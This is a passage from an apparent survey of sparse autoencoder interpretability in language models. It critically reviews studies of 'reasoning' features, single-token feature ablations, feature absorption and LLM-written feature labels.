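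The evidence that the feature for drinks represents meaning is slightly better, since "cup of" and "drank" have no words in common but both introduce something to drink. But a detector for a few fixed phrases would behave the same way on these examples. A phrase such as "the World Cup of Darts" could help distinguish the two explanations. If the feature fires on "Darts", it is probably responding to "cup of" and not to drinking.

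The same approach works for unit B. The sentence "At the River Street branch, she asked the bank" contains the word "river", but the bank is a financial one. If the unit fires, it is probably responding to the word. If it doesn't fire, it may be responding to the meaning, although "branch" could also be cancelling the effect of "river". The clues have to come before "bank" because later words can't affect the vector there.

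A stricter test keeps the earlier words and changes only their order. "The dog that bit the vet barked" and "The vet that bit the dog barked" contain the same words and end with the same token. If a unit's activation on "barked" differs between them, an unordered tally of words can't explain it. Grammar still might not be the cause, since "dog" is nearer to "barked" in the second sentence and some attention heads attend more to nearby tokens. Putting more words between the nouns and the verb, and varying which noun is closer, would help separate the effects of distance and grammar.

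Few studies control the words this carefully. Research on reasoning features comes closest, by inserting trigger words into unrelated text and paraphrasing reasoning passages to remove those words.

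## Testing claims about reasoning features

Reasoning models are language models trained further to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively" are much more common in these chains than in ordinary worked solutions. An SAE feature that is far more active on reasoning text than on other text may therefore represent reasoning, or it may only respond to these words. Several teams have concluded that such features represent reasoning, and a later team designed tests to check whether the words alone could explain the features' activity.

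### Finding the candidates

Most searches for reasoning features start by comparing two kinds of text. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein ran Pythia models on school maths problems with and without a prompt for step-by-step reasoning. Copying a small set of features from the runs with that prompt into the runs without it made the answer more probable.

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, started from words instead. They studied a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that had learned to reason from the output of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. They compared how often each word appears in R1's reasoning and in reference solutions to the same problems, dropped words that are common in books, and picked ten of the rest as a reasoning vocabulary. Each feature then got a score:

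ReasonScore = (share of activation near the ten words) × H^0.7 − (share of activation elsewhere)

A feature's share is its average activation divided by the sum of all features' averages. "Near" covers the two tokens before a vocabulary word and the three after it. H runs from 0 to 1 and measures how evenly the feature's activation is spread over the ten reasoning words. A feature that fires around only one of them has an H of 0 and can't get a positive score, but a feature that fired on all ten regardless of context would score very high.

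Galichin and colleagues kept the 200 highest-scoring features out of 65,536 in layer 19. They read examples of each and judged that 46 represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

### The evidence from steering

To show that these features affect reasoning, the researchers turned up individual features while the model solved problems. This table gives the accuracy for four of the features. The numbers in brackets are the average length of the reasoning, in thousands of tokens. AIME and MATH-500 are sets of maths problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of hard science questions.

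| Feature turned up | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% (12.4) | 93.2% (3.9) | 50.0% (7.9) |
| 4395 | 56.7% (14.7) | 95.4% (4.1) | 52.0% (8.5) |
| 16778 | 56.7% (14.1) | 94.0% (4.7) | 51.0% (9.0) |
| 61104 | 66.7% (12.0) | 95.0% (3.6) | 53.0% (7.5) |
| 3942 | 56.7% (11.1) | 93.0% (3.4) | 46.5% (6.7) |

The largest gain, 13.4 points on AIME, is four of its 30 problems. The MATH-500 gains partly reflect selection, because the team first tried all 46 features on MATH-500 and continued with the nine that did best, plus feature 3942. The other 37 features made little difference to accuracy or lowered it, by 4 points at most. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the best result, since feature 61104 shortened the reasoning on all three benchmarks.

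*Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) reports similar gains of 3.34 and 4.80 points on two maths tests for a reasoning version of Llama, which also produced longer reasoning.

Galichin and colleagues also looked for the 46 features in autoencoders for the original Llama model, before its reasoning training. They found none, and only 4% after training the autoencoder further on the original model's activations on reasoning text. When they used both the reasoning model and reasoning text, they found 51 to 60%. This is some evidence that the features are not simple word detectors, because "wait" occurs just as often in the reasoning text whichever model processes it.

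However, a feature counted as present only if its decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with one in the other autoencoder. A detector for "wait" that pointed in a different direction would have counted as absent. Paulo and Belrose found that most features do not recur in a second autoencoder trained on the same model and data, so a missing match is weak evidence that the model lacks the feature. The 46 features also came from an autoencoder for the reasoning model, so the comparison favours other autoencoders for that model.

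### A stricter definition

George Ma and colleagues set out to test such claims in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They require a genuine reasoning feature to meet three criteria:

- **Reasoning specificity:** it is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text.
- **Non-spurious correlation:** it stays inactive on text that contains typical reasoning phrases but no reasoning.
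- **Semantic invariance:** it stays active when someone rewrites the reasoning in a different style or vocabulary.

They took reasoning text from two collections, one of hard maths problems (s1K) and one of questions from many fields (General Inquiry), and ordinary text from the Pile, a large general corpus. They cut the text into pieces of at most 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest activation in each piece. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d:

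d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on ordinary text) / pooled standard deviation

The 100 features with the highest d became the candidates. Their average d was between 0.68 and 1.04, so they separate the two kinds of text fairly well.

Ma and colleagues repeated this in 22 configurations. The 14 main ones use both text collections on three layers in each of two Gemma 3 models and one layer in the Llama reasoning model. The other eight use older models or different ways of ranking features. For the Llama reasoning model, they used Galichin and colleagues' autoencoder but picked their own candidate features from it, so they tested the usual way of finding reasoning features and not the 46 features directly.

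### Putting the words into ordinary text

If a candidate feature represents reasoning, it shouldn't activate on ordinary text just because a few words that strongly activate it have been added. For each candidate, Ma and colleagues found the tokens and short phrases on which the feature had the highest average activation in reasoning text. They inserted some of these into 500 pieces of ordinary text and compared the feature's activation with that on 500 unaltered pieces.

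They tried eight methods. Four of them used three tokens from the feature's top ten, which they put at the start, scattered through the text, swapped for random words or added as a list. The other methods inserted two-word or three-word phrases, or tokens together with words that often come before them. Each feature's class depends on the method that had the largest effect. The totals for the 14 main configurations are:

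| Class | Largest effect (d) | Candidates | Range across configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 614 of 1,400 (44%) | 23–66% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 167 (12%) | 6–16% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 255 (18%) | 14–25% |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2, or not significant | 364 (26%) | 10–55% |

The paper's main result is that 45 to 90% of candidates, counting the first three classes together, responded to the inserted tokens. The paper reports this range for all 22 configurations, but it is correct only for the 14 main ones, and the range for all 22 is 43 to 96%. The results also depend heavily on the model, with only 1 to 8% of candidates showing a large effect in the two Gemma 2 models.

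### How strong an effect is needed?

The boundary of 0.2 is low. Suppose a feature is at zero on all unaltered texts and fires at one fixed strength on a fraction p of the altered ones. Then

d = √(2p / (1 − p))

A feature counts as weakly token-driven if it fires on just 2% of the altered texts, and as token-driven if it fires on about 24%. Such a feature can respond to the inserted words, but it doesn't fire on most of the altered texts, so context must matter too.

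A true word detector could get a similar score. If the three inserted tokens are chosen at random from a feature's top ten, and the detector responds to only one of the ten, its word appears in only 30% of the texts, which gives a d of about 0.93. A feature that responds to all ten tokens, but only in 30% of contexts, gets the same d, so the effect size alone can't distinguish the two.

Choosing the best of eight methods is a fairly small problem. With 500 texts in each group, d varies by chance with a standard deviation of only about 0.06, so even eight attempts would rarely produce 0.2. A bigger concern is that some methods insert several words in a row, and a feature that activates only when all of them are present is an n-gram detector. Ma and colleagues report which method worked best for only one configuration. In that configuration, the simplest method, adding tokens at the start,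 had the largest effect for about 70% of candidates.

It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the particular words. The comparison was with unaltered text, and inserting three unrelated tokens might also disturb some features. A control with random tokens would measure that disturbance.

In one Gemma 3 configuration, the inserted tokens raised the mean activation from 416.5 to 549.8, close to the 558.3 on reasoning text. The median rose from 26.2 to 68.5, compared with 144.2 on reasoning text, so by that measure the tokens account for only about a third of the difference. A few very active features probably dominate the means.

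The share of a candidate's activation that falls on its 30 strongest tokens averaged between 0.40 and 0.71 across the main configurations, but a higher share didn't reliably mean that more candidates responded to injected tokens. In the configuration with the lowest average, 90% of candidates responded, compared with 64% in the one with the highest. A feature can fire on many different tokens and still respond when three of its strongest tokens are inserted, so injection doesn't show that a feature depends on a short list of words.

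The team's method of picking candidates may also have favoured words. Taking the highest activation in each piece of text works well for a feature that fires once on "wait", but it discards most of the evidence from a feature that is slightly more active throughout. Suppose a feature averages 1.5 per token in reasoning text and 1.0 elsewhere, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. Averaging over 64 tokens gives a d of 4, while taking the highest activation gives only about 1.1. Features that stay active through a whole line of reasoning could therefore rank below simple word detectors.

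### Counterexamples for the remaining features

Inserted tokens had little effect on the context-dependent candidates, so Ma and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to test them. They gave it each feature's strongest tokens and examples of its activation, and asked what pattern the feature might detect. Gemini then wrote text with that pattern but without reasoning, and paraphrased the reasoning examples that activated the feature most strongly.

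A text without reasoning counted against the feature if it produced more than half of the highest activation on the reasoning examples. A paraphrase counted against it if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped early once three of each kind had counted against the feature. The team tested 248 features from the main configurations. Gemini classified none of them as genuine reasoning features, with high confidence in 236 cases.

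Some of the examples are convincing. Gemini described one Gemma 3 feature as a detector for first-person accounts that combine words like "first" and "next" with "effectively" or "thoroughly". The feature fired on a text about someone filtering a colony's water supply and inspecting its tanks, but not on a rewritten subtraction problem about a child who gives away stickers, even though the rewrite still explained how to find the answer.

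Other examples are weaker. One of the original passages describes someone thinking about which recent advances in AI to mention. The paraphrase states that generative AI is advancing rapidly, which keeps the conclusion but leaves out the thinking that led to it. A feature for deliberation should not activate on this paraphrase.

Another feature fired on a plan for packing china, in which the speaker decides to wrap the plates separately and cushion the cups first. Ma and colleagues treat this as text without reasoning, but Wang and colleagues include planning among the five kinds of reasoning in their own tests. The result also depends on how hard Gemini searches, since three successes in 50 attempts are enough for a feature to fail. It would help to know how often a well-established concept feature, such as one for a famous bridge, passes the same test.

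### Why sparsity might favour cues

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect word-like features. They represent the model's vector on reasoning text as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is a direction that every reasoning text shares, such as the one for "wait". The vector g represents everything that differs between texts, such as wording and the order of steps, and varies randomly over k − 1 other directions. The autoencoder has one feature for each direction, so without a sparsity penalty it could reconstruct h perfectly.

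With a penalty of λ times the sum of the activations' sizes, the best solution moves every activation towards zero by λ/2, and sets it to exactly zero if it was smaller than that. The cue keeps a − λ/2. The variation has a fixed total size, so the more directions it covers, the smaller each part is and the more of it the penalty removes. The theorem states that the expected squared size of what remains is at most

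b² √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

For example, if a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.5, the cue's activation falls from 1 to 0.75, which keeps 56% of its squared size. If the variation covers four directions, about 42% of its squared size remains on average, but if it covers 100 directions, only 0.24% remains. Autoencoders with a fixed number of active features show a similar result. With ten active features and 1,000 directions, they keep at most 17% of the variation.

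The theorem assumes that reasoning texts share only the cue. If they also shared a direction for revising a plan, the autoencoder could keep that direction as easily as the one for "wait". The theorem therefore shows that sparsity favours whatever is stable across texts, and whether that includes more than words is an empirical question. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their tests. The theorem is separate from Dooms and Wilhelm's argument that training favours common tokens because they occur often.

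### Can a "wait" feature take part in reasoning?

Ma and colleagues found no improvement in their own steering test, in which they amplified the three highest-ranked features in one layer of the larger Gemma 3 model. Accuracy on AIME went from 26.7% to 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% for the three features, and on GPQA from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. Several of these drops are large, although they describe the changes as minimal in their abstract. Their results don't contradict those of Galichin and colleagues, who used a different model and reported the best of many features, most of which had not helped either.

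Ma and colleagues argue that steering can't settle the question. Turning up a detector for "wait" may make the model write "wait", and that word may then lead the model to reconsider its answer.

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, tested whether raising the scores of words typical of a reasoning strategy, such as backtracking, is enough to bring out that strategy. They chose features that raise the scores of such words and kept those that worked best in trials. They then compared steering with these features to raising the words' scores directly. On AIME problems, judges found that steering brought out the intended strategy in 76% of cases, while raising the scores directly did so in 41%. In one example, raising the score of "another" made the model write "another value" and continue the same kind of check, while steering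 made it try a different approach.

This comparison is less decisive than it looks because the main experiments add the feature at the model's last layer, where apparently only normalisation and the unembedding remain. Adding a feature there shifts scores across the whole vocabulary in a fixed pattern, so it may work better only because it promotes more of the right words. But in Qwen3-8B, features from about layer 20 of 36 onwards also controlled strategies well, and later layers can process those features further.

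Fang and colleagues also found that ReasonScore, which selects features that fire near reasoning words, is a poor way to find features that control reasoning. In the Llama reasoning model, only 33% of the features it selected could control reasoning, compared with 61% of those selected by their effect on the output.

Some features that affect "wait" do more than produce the word. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) trained a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that covers two models at once, on the Llama reasoning model and its original version. They selected the 50 features that most raise the probability of "wait" and the 50 that most lower it. Turning up many of the features that raise it made the model write "wait" repeatedly. Among the features that lower it, one made the model return to its initial approach and another made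 it express uncertainty.

But changing how a model reasons doesn't necessarily improve its answers. Troitskii and colleagues steered with four of these features on 100 maths problems. All four made the answers 21 to 45% longer, but accuracy was 84%, 81%, 79% and 61%, compared with 81% without steering.

A feature that detects only the word "wait" could still be useful to the model. *Oops, Wait* (2026) finds that "wait" often appears near a sudden rise in the probability of the final answer. The word tends to introduce a new idea before the rise and a check after it. Later parts of the model could use the feature to recognise these moments, although the feature alone wouldn't distinguish a new idea from a check.

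### Looking beyond single features

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features that represent reasoning and nothing else. They do not rule out that a feature responds to both a cue and the reasoning around it, or that the information is spread over many features.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found a direction that seems to be neither a word detector nor a genuine reasoning feature. They calculated it without an autoencoder, by averaging the model's vectors shortly before it backtracks, usually around the start of the previous sentence, and subtracting the overall average. Adding this direction at layer 10 made the Llama reasoning model backtrack more. A direction calculated from the original Llama model had a similar effect on the reasoning model, but adding it to the original model didn't cause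 backtracking.

The direction from the original model doesn't directly raise the scores of "wait" or "but", so it doesn't simply promote those words. But it is active in many texts without backtracking, and sometimes inactive when the model does backtrack. It would fail Ma and colleagues' criteria even though it influences backtracking. Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals that the model combines. They measured backtracking mainly by how often the model writes "wait" or "hmm", and checked this measure against human and GPT-4o judgments.

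Later tests of token-level autoencoders mostly support Ma and colleagues' caution. Wang and colleagues extended the backtracking test described earlier to four other kinds of reasoning and added passages that kept the cue words without the reasoning. They scored each feature by averaging the share of reasoning passages without cue words that it detected and the share of passages without reasoning that it ignored. A feature that never fires would score 50%. The standard autoencoder's features scored 46.6% and the temporal autoencoder's 25.9%. Versions trained on whole passages, with a loss that combined the passage and its neighbour, scored 59 to 64%.

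The passages without reasoning contained words that had activated the token-level features, which made the test especially hard for those features. Wang and colleagues also tried averaging the standard autoencoder's activations over 128-token pieces instead of using the highest activation. The share of original passages that the backtracking feature detected then fell by 31 percentage points, but the share of passages with only the cue words that it correctly ignored rose by 24 points. The same brief activations evidently helped the feature find real backtracking and caused many of its false alarms.

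*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* tests whether a combination of token-level features does better. It trained a small network to predict properties of a reasoning step from either the features at the step's last token or a learned summary of the features at all its tokens. For most properties, neither input gave much better predictions than simple statistical guesses. Features trained on whole steps predicted step correctness with accuracy at least 10 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common answer. The model's vectors therefore contain information about the quality of its reasoning that these token-level features largely miss.

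## Removing features tied to one token

A feature that responds to a single word may be just a by-product of how the autoencoder was trained, or the model may depend on it. One way to find out is to remove the feature and see what changes. Liu and Deng did this for features with clear token lists. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues did it on a much larger scale, searching 3.9 million SAE features from six models for those tied to one word, then removing thousands of them.

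The SAEs come from three families trained in different ways. GemmaScope uses JumpReLU, which gives every feature its own activation threshold. LlamaScope was trained with TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features at each token, and was then converted to JumpReLU. BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active features. The GPT-2 SAEs are Bloom's, and the team groups them with GemmaScope.

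### Finding single-token features

The first detector lists the 20 tokens that activate a feature most. If v₁ and v₂ are the two highest activations, it computes

gap = (v₁ − v₂) / v₁

purity = (places in the list filled by forms of the commonest word) / 20

A feature qualifies if its gap is at least 0.3, its purity is at least 0.6 and its top token begins a word. For example, a GPT-2 feature for "follow" has a gap of 0.40, and its purity is 1 because every token on its list is a form of that word. A feature for "Parks" also qualifies, with a purity of 0.64, although its list includes "Recreation".

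These rules miss some word detectors, such as a feature that fires equally on "title" and "Title" and so has a gap of 0. Like token entropy, they also leave out occurrences of the word that don't activate the feature, so they can't show whether the feature needs context.

The number of features that qualify in GPT-2 Small depends heavily on the thresholds:

| Minimum gap | Minimum purity | Must begin a word | Features | Share of all 294,912 |
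|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.4 | No | 12,847 | 4.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | No | 7,171 | 2.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | No | 4,227 | 1.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | Yes | 364 | 0.12% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | Yes | 148 | 0.05% |

The 364 features make up 0.12% of the features across all 12 layers. Cho and colleagues report 1.48% because they divide by the 24,576 features in one layer.

The rule about beginning a word has the largest effect. Without it, the count is almost 12 times as high. The rule makes sense in a search for whole words, but a feature that fires on a fragment such as "vard" can also be explained at the token level. In layer 8, only one feature meets all three rules, although Dooms and Wilhelm's hand labels suggest that more than half of the features there represent one token or a few.

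Of the 364 features, 331 (91%) are in layer 0. Cho and colleagues suggest that this layer encodes the token before attention brings in information from other positions. If so, every feature in layer 0 depends only on the token and its position, but just 1.35% of them count as tied to one token. The others presumably respond to longer or more mixed lists of tokens. A low count of single-token features is therefore poor evidence that the remaining features depend on context.

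### Larger models and a second detector

The share of features that the first detector flags as single-token falls with model size across three models, from 1.48% in GPT-2 Small to 0.47% in Gemma-2-2B and 0.14% in Gemma-2-9B. The share is close to zero in the two models with LlamaScope autoencoders, and is about 46 times lower in Llama-3.1-8B than in Gemma-2-9B. The team doesn't draw a firm trend from three models, and warns that the Gemma and Llama results also differ in model, tokeniser and training data.

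The Llama result is partly due to the detector. Converting LlamaScope from TopK to JumpReLU changed the pattern of activations, so the first detector finds almost no token-tied features there. A second detector therefore works without activations. It compares each feature's decoder vector with every token's embedding and takes the closest token as the feature's target. The feature counts as tied to that token if their cosine similarity is above 0.2 and the gap in similarity between the two closest tokens is in the top 1% for that layer.

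The second detector finds 2,626 features in Gemma-2-2B (0.62% of all its features), 3,759 in Gemma-2-9B (0.55%) and 2,872 in Llama-3.1-8B (0.27%). The decline between the two Gemma models nearly disappears, and the 46-fold difference from Llama shrinks to a factor of two. In layer 0 of Gemma-2-9B, the detector finds 76 features, or 0.46%, compared with 0.01% in the paper's comparison of model sizes.

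However, the second detector can hide real differences because it never selects more than about 1% of a layer's features. Layer 1 of Llama reaches that limit, with 328 of 32,768 features. So neither detector gives a reliable estimate of how common word-detecting features are.

The second detector also ignores what activates a feature. Gemma uses the same embeddings for input and output, so a decoder vector close to the embedding of "al" could belong to a feature that fires on "al" or to one that predicts it. In layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, the detector assigns "al" to one feature in each of two autoencoders. Their labels are "the word et" and "et al. citation abbreviation", so at least the first feature probably fires on "et" and predicts "al".

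### What removal does to the token's score

The team ablated features from the second detector. Wherever a feature was active, they subtracted its activation times its decoder vector from the model's vector, ran the remaining layers and recorded the change in the logit of the feature's token. They averaged the changes over 4,096 passages of 128 tokens each. For comparison, they removed other features with similar average activations from the same autoencoder.

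In 178 of 208 layers, the token's logit fell significantly more than it did for the comparison features. The 208 layers come from seven combinations of model and autoencoder:

| Model | Autoencoders | Layers with a significant fall | Median change in logit | Features whose token kept its rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | 70.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | 68.0% |
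| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 62.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | 90.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | 68.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 95.5% |

The effect is widespread but usually tiny. A fall of 0.0024 in a token's logit reduces its odds against any other token by about 0.2%. But removal changed the logit by more than 0.1 for 58% of features tied to numbers, 38% of those tied to function words, and only 13% of those tied to ordinary nouns, which make up about half of the total.

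A model can give the token a lower score without predicting text less well. The word after "bank" is rarely "bank" again, so a lower score for "bank" could even improve the prediction. Most of the token detectors in OPT lower the score of their own token. Measuring the loss on real text, as Gurnee and colleagues did when they removed a neuron for French, would show more directly whether the model needs these features.

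Removing these features also risks being a circular test, because the second detector selects decoder vectors that point towards a token's embedding, and in Gemma that direction also raises the token's score. Removing such a vector should therefore lower the score almost by definition, at least in late layers. To check this, Cho and colleagues compared the single-token features with others that were about equally close to the same token's embedding. In five layers of Gemma-2-2B, the median change was −0.0032 for the single-token features and almost exactly zero for the 315 closely matched ones, so direction alone doesn't explain the result in those layers.

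Llama had no close matches in the four layers checked. In layer 1, the nearest available features lowered the logit by 1.32 on average, compared with 1.91 for the single-token features, so much of the effect in that layer may come from the direction of the vector.

### Early and late removals

Removing a feature from a late layer affects the output more than removing one from an early layer, as in Liu and Deng's ablations. With GemmaScope on Gemma-2-2B, removing a feature lowered its token's logit by an average of 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last quarter.

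Removing early features instead disturbs the layers that follow. The team applied the logit lens at every later layer and measured how much the token's score changed. In the same autoencoders, the total disturbance was about seven times as large for features in the first quarter of the layers as for those in the last quarter.

Early features have more layers after them, which inflates this ratio. In a model with 26 layers, a feature in the first quarter has about 22 later layers on average, and a feature in the last quarter has about three. The ratio would therefore be seven or more even if early and late removals disturbed each later layer equally. The result shows that early removals spread through the network, but not that they affect each later layer more strongly than late removals do.

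### Does another feature hold the same token?

The last column of the ablation table tests for redundancy. The team used the logit lens to rank the feature's token among all tokens, before and after removing the feature, in the feature's own layer. They counted a token as keeping its rank if its new rank was no more than twice the old one. The paper calls this "recovery", but the measurement comes before any later layer could compensate for the removal. If a token keeps its rank, something else in the same vector must be supporting it.

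Suppose the top-ranked token has a score of 12, the second-ranked token has a score of 5, and three features each contribute 4 to the top token's score. Removing one of these features leaves 8, so the token stays first. If a single feature had contributed all 12, removing it would drop the token far down the ranking.

When LlamaScope features were removed, the token kept its rank 96 to 98% of the time. Cho and colleagues conclude that these features are locally redundant and that the model relies more on individual GemmaScope and BatchTopK features. Removing LlamaScope features significantly disturbed later layers for only about a third of the starting layers, compared with 92 to 100% for the other two families.

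The Llama figures don't fit this explanation well. Llama-3.1-8B has the highest share of tokens that kept their rank, but also by far the largest median fall in the final logit. This is probably because Llama's embeddings are untied, so in an early layer the logit lens may barely pick up the input token, and the rank would hardly move whatever feature is removed. Later layers can still use the feature, which would explain the large effect on the output.

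The study also uses LlamaScope autoencoders only for Llama and GemmaScope autoencoders only for Gemma, so the difference between the autoencoder families could come from the models.

Comparisons within one model are better evidence that the autoencoder matters. In 627 cases in the two smaller Gemma models, GemmaScope and BatchTopK each had a feature for the same token in the same layer. Removing the BatchTopK feature lowered the token's rank by 278 places on average, compared with 196 for the GemmaScope feature. For "al" in layer 22, the logit fell by 2.72 with BatchTopK and by 0.38 with GemmaScope.

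The activation function doesn't seem to be the cause. In layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, the team compared TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders of equal width on 142 shared tokens. This time removing the JumpReLU features had the larger effect, an average drop of 311 places compared with 200 for TopK. Differences in training data, width and the scaling of the decoder vectors are among the remaining possible causes.

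For TopK, the effect also depends on the number of active features. In the same layer, the logit fell by an average of 0.152 when the autoencoder could use 25 features at a time, 0.094 with 50, 0.060 with 75 and 0.036 with 100. This may be because each feature has to represent more of the vector when fewer can be active. The JumpReLU versions showed no such trend, with a fall of about 0.04 at every sparsity level.

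All of these comparisons used the same language model, so the effect of removing features depends partly on how the autoencoder divides the model's vector among them. A small effect therefore doesn't show that the token is unimportant to the model.

### When a word feature takes over a general one

A feature for one word can also hold information one would expect to find elsewhere. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found this by studying how Gemma-2-2B represents first letters. Spelling suits this kind of study because every token has a known correct answer. They gave the model prompts such as "mirth has the first letter: M" and trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to read the first letter from the model's vector at the word. They then looked for GemmaScope features that also identified the first letter.

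Feature 6510 in layer 3 seems to detect words that begin with S. It fires on "snake", "soggy", "steam" and "soccer", but not on "short", although the probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. Judged by its top tokens, it would look like a plain word detector.

Feature 1085 also adds the information that the word starts with S. Its decoder vector has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's S direction, compared with 0.52 for the general feature, 6510, but it fires about five times as strongly. Since 5 × 0.12 = 0.60, it adds about as much of the S direction as feature 6510 would have.

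Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model uses the feature's S component by measuring the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other letters. Removing feature 1085 on "short" lowered this difference by more than 6, while no other feature had an effect above 0.5. When they repeated the removal but left the S component in place, the effect disappeared, so the model was using the word feature for its spelling information.

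They call this feature absorption, and it follows from the way sparse autoencoders are trained. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for "short", at right angles and each of length 1. The model's vector for "short" is s + w. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1:

| | Reads | Writes | Activation on "short" | Activation on other S words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General feature | s − δw | s | 1 − δ | 1 |
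| Word feature | w | w + δs | 1 | 0 |

The reconstruction of "short" is (1 − δ)s + (w + δs) = s + w, which is exact for every δ. But the activations sum to 2 − δ, so the sparsity penalty is lowest at δ = 1, when the general feature does not fire. If the autoencoder keeps decoder vectors at length 1, the word feature's activation must be √2, or about 1.41, which is still less than 2. Absorption requires only that a specific feature never occur without the general one, so it should also affect categories such as nouns or women's names.

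Absorption was only partial in simulations where the strength of the general property varied. The general feature still fired on the absorbed cases, but at 0.22 instead of 1. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use "absorption" in *HiPACE* for something closer to the reverse, in which one direction for a family such as fruit replaces separate features for apples and pears.

### How often features are absorbed

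Chanin and colleagues define the absorption rate as the number of absorbed cases divided by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly. A case counts as absorbed if all the main features for the letter are inactive and a single other feature, pointing slightly in the probe's direction, has by far the largest effect when removed. The rate was higher in wider and sparser autoencoders. It is probably an underestimate, since it excludes partial absorption and absorption by several features. It also can't be measured beyond layer 17, because by then attention has moved the spelling information to the position where the model answers.

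*SAEBench* measures how much each feature contributes to the probe direction, instead of removing features. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) ran the SAEBench tests on autoencoders for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each with 65,536 features and about 40 active at a time. The absorption rate was 0.49 for the BatchTopK autoencoder and 0.05 for the Matryoshka one.

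A Matryoshka SAE contains several dictionaries nested inside one another, and each must reconstruct the model's vector by itself. The smallest has 2,048 features, too few for a feature per word, so it needs general features that work without the more specific ones in the larger dictionaries. The Matryoshka version explained 70% of the variance, slightly less than the 72% for BatchTopK. Most of the absorption in the BatchTopK dictionary was therefore avoidable, and is weak evidence of how the language model itself organises spelling.

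The same thing happens to features that are about more than spelling. In a small model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues found that one feature in a dictionary of 300 fired on female words, including "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. Describing the new feature as "the name Lily" would correctly identify when it fires but omit that it also represents the name as female.

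Absorption makes it harder to change a model's behaviour through a general feature. Chanin and colleagues tried to make Gemma give the wrong first letter for a word by switching off the feature for the true letter and switching on the feature for another. This worked completely for some words and not at all for others, and it worked less well with larger dictionaries.

It can also distort tests that change a text's wording. A feature for a real concept could fail Ma and colleagues' paraphrase test if the new wording contained a word or phrase with its own feature, even though the model's vector still contained the concept. A token table would predict the S feature almost perfectly by storing a zero for "short", but it wouldn't reveal that the model still represents "short" as a word that begins with S.

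## Where written explanations go wrong

Most people who use a unit's description read only a short label, usually written by another language model, and never see the unit's weights or its full range of activations. The label can describe a unit that responds to a word as responding to context, or the reverse, and the usual way of producing labels encourages both mistakes.

### How a language model labels a unit

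Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, survey the labelling methods, many of which extend the one that Bills and colleagues applied to GPT-2 XL. The standard process has four steps:

1. Run the model on a corpus and record the unit's activation at every token.
2. Select passages in which the unit is most active.
3. Mark the active tokens, and ask a language model, the explainer, what the passages have in common.
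4. Ask a language model, the scorer, to use the resulting label to predict where the unit is active.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used a typical set-up, in which GPT-4.1 read the 40 strongest examples of each feature. Each example was centred on the active token and included 32 tokens of the surrounding text.

For the fourth step, the research group EleutherAI developed two alternatives to simulation scoring that need less compute. In detection, the scorer takes whole passages and predicts which ones activate the feature. In fuzzing, it takes passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature.

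*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for diagnosing faulty labels and names two kinds of mistake. "Missed syntax" means that a label leaves out a surface pattern, such as a shared part of a word. This happens, for example, when a unit that detects a word is given a concept label. "Missed context" means that a label leaves out a shared topic, domain or tone, as when a unit that needs context is given a word label.

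According to Kim and colleagues, a low fuzzing score beside a high detection score suggests that the explainer captured the context but missed a pattern in the tokens. But a wrong label can score well on both tests. Suppose the explainer labels unit B, which fires on "bank" in river text, as "the word bank". In fuzzing, the correct marks are all on "bank", so the scorer identifies them easily. In detection, as in simulation scoring, few of the random passages contain "bank", so the scorer gets almost every passage right using this label.

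### What the explainer sees

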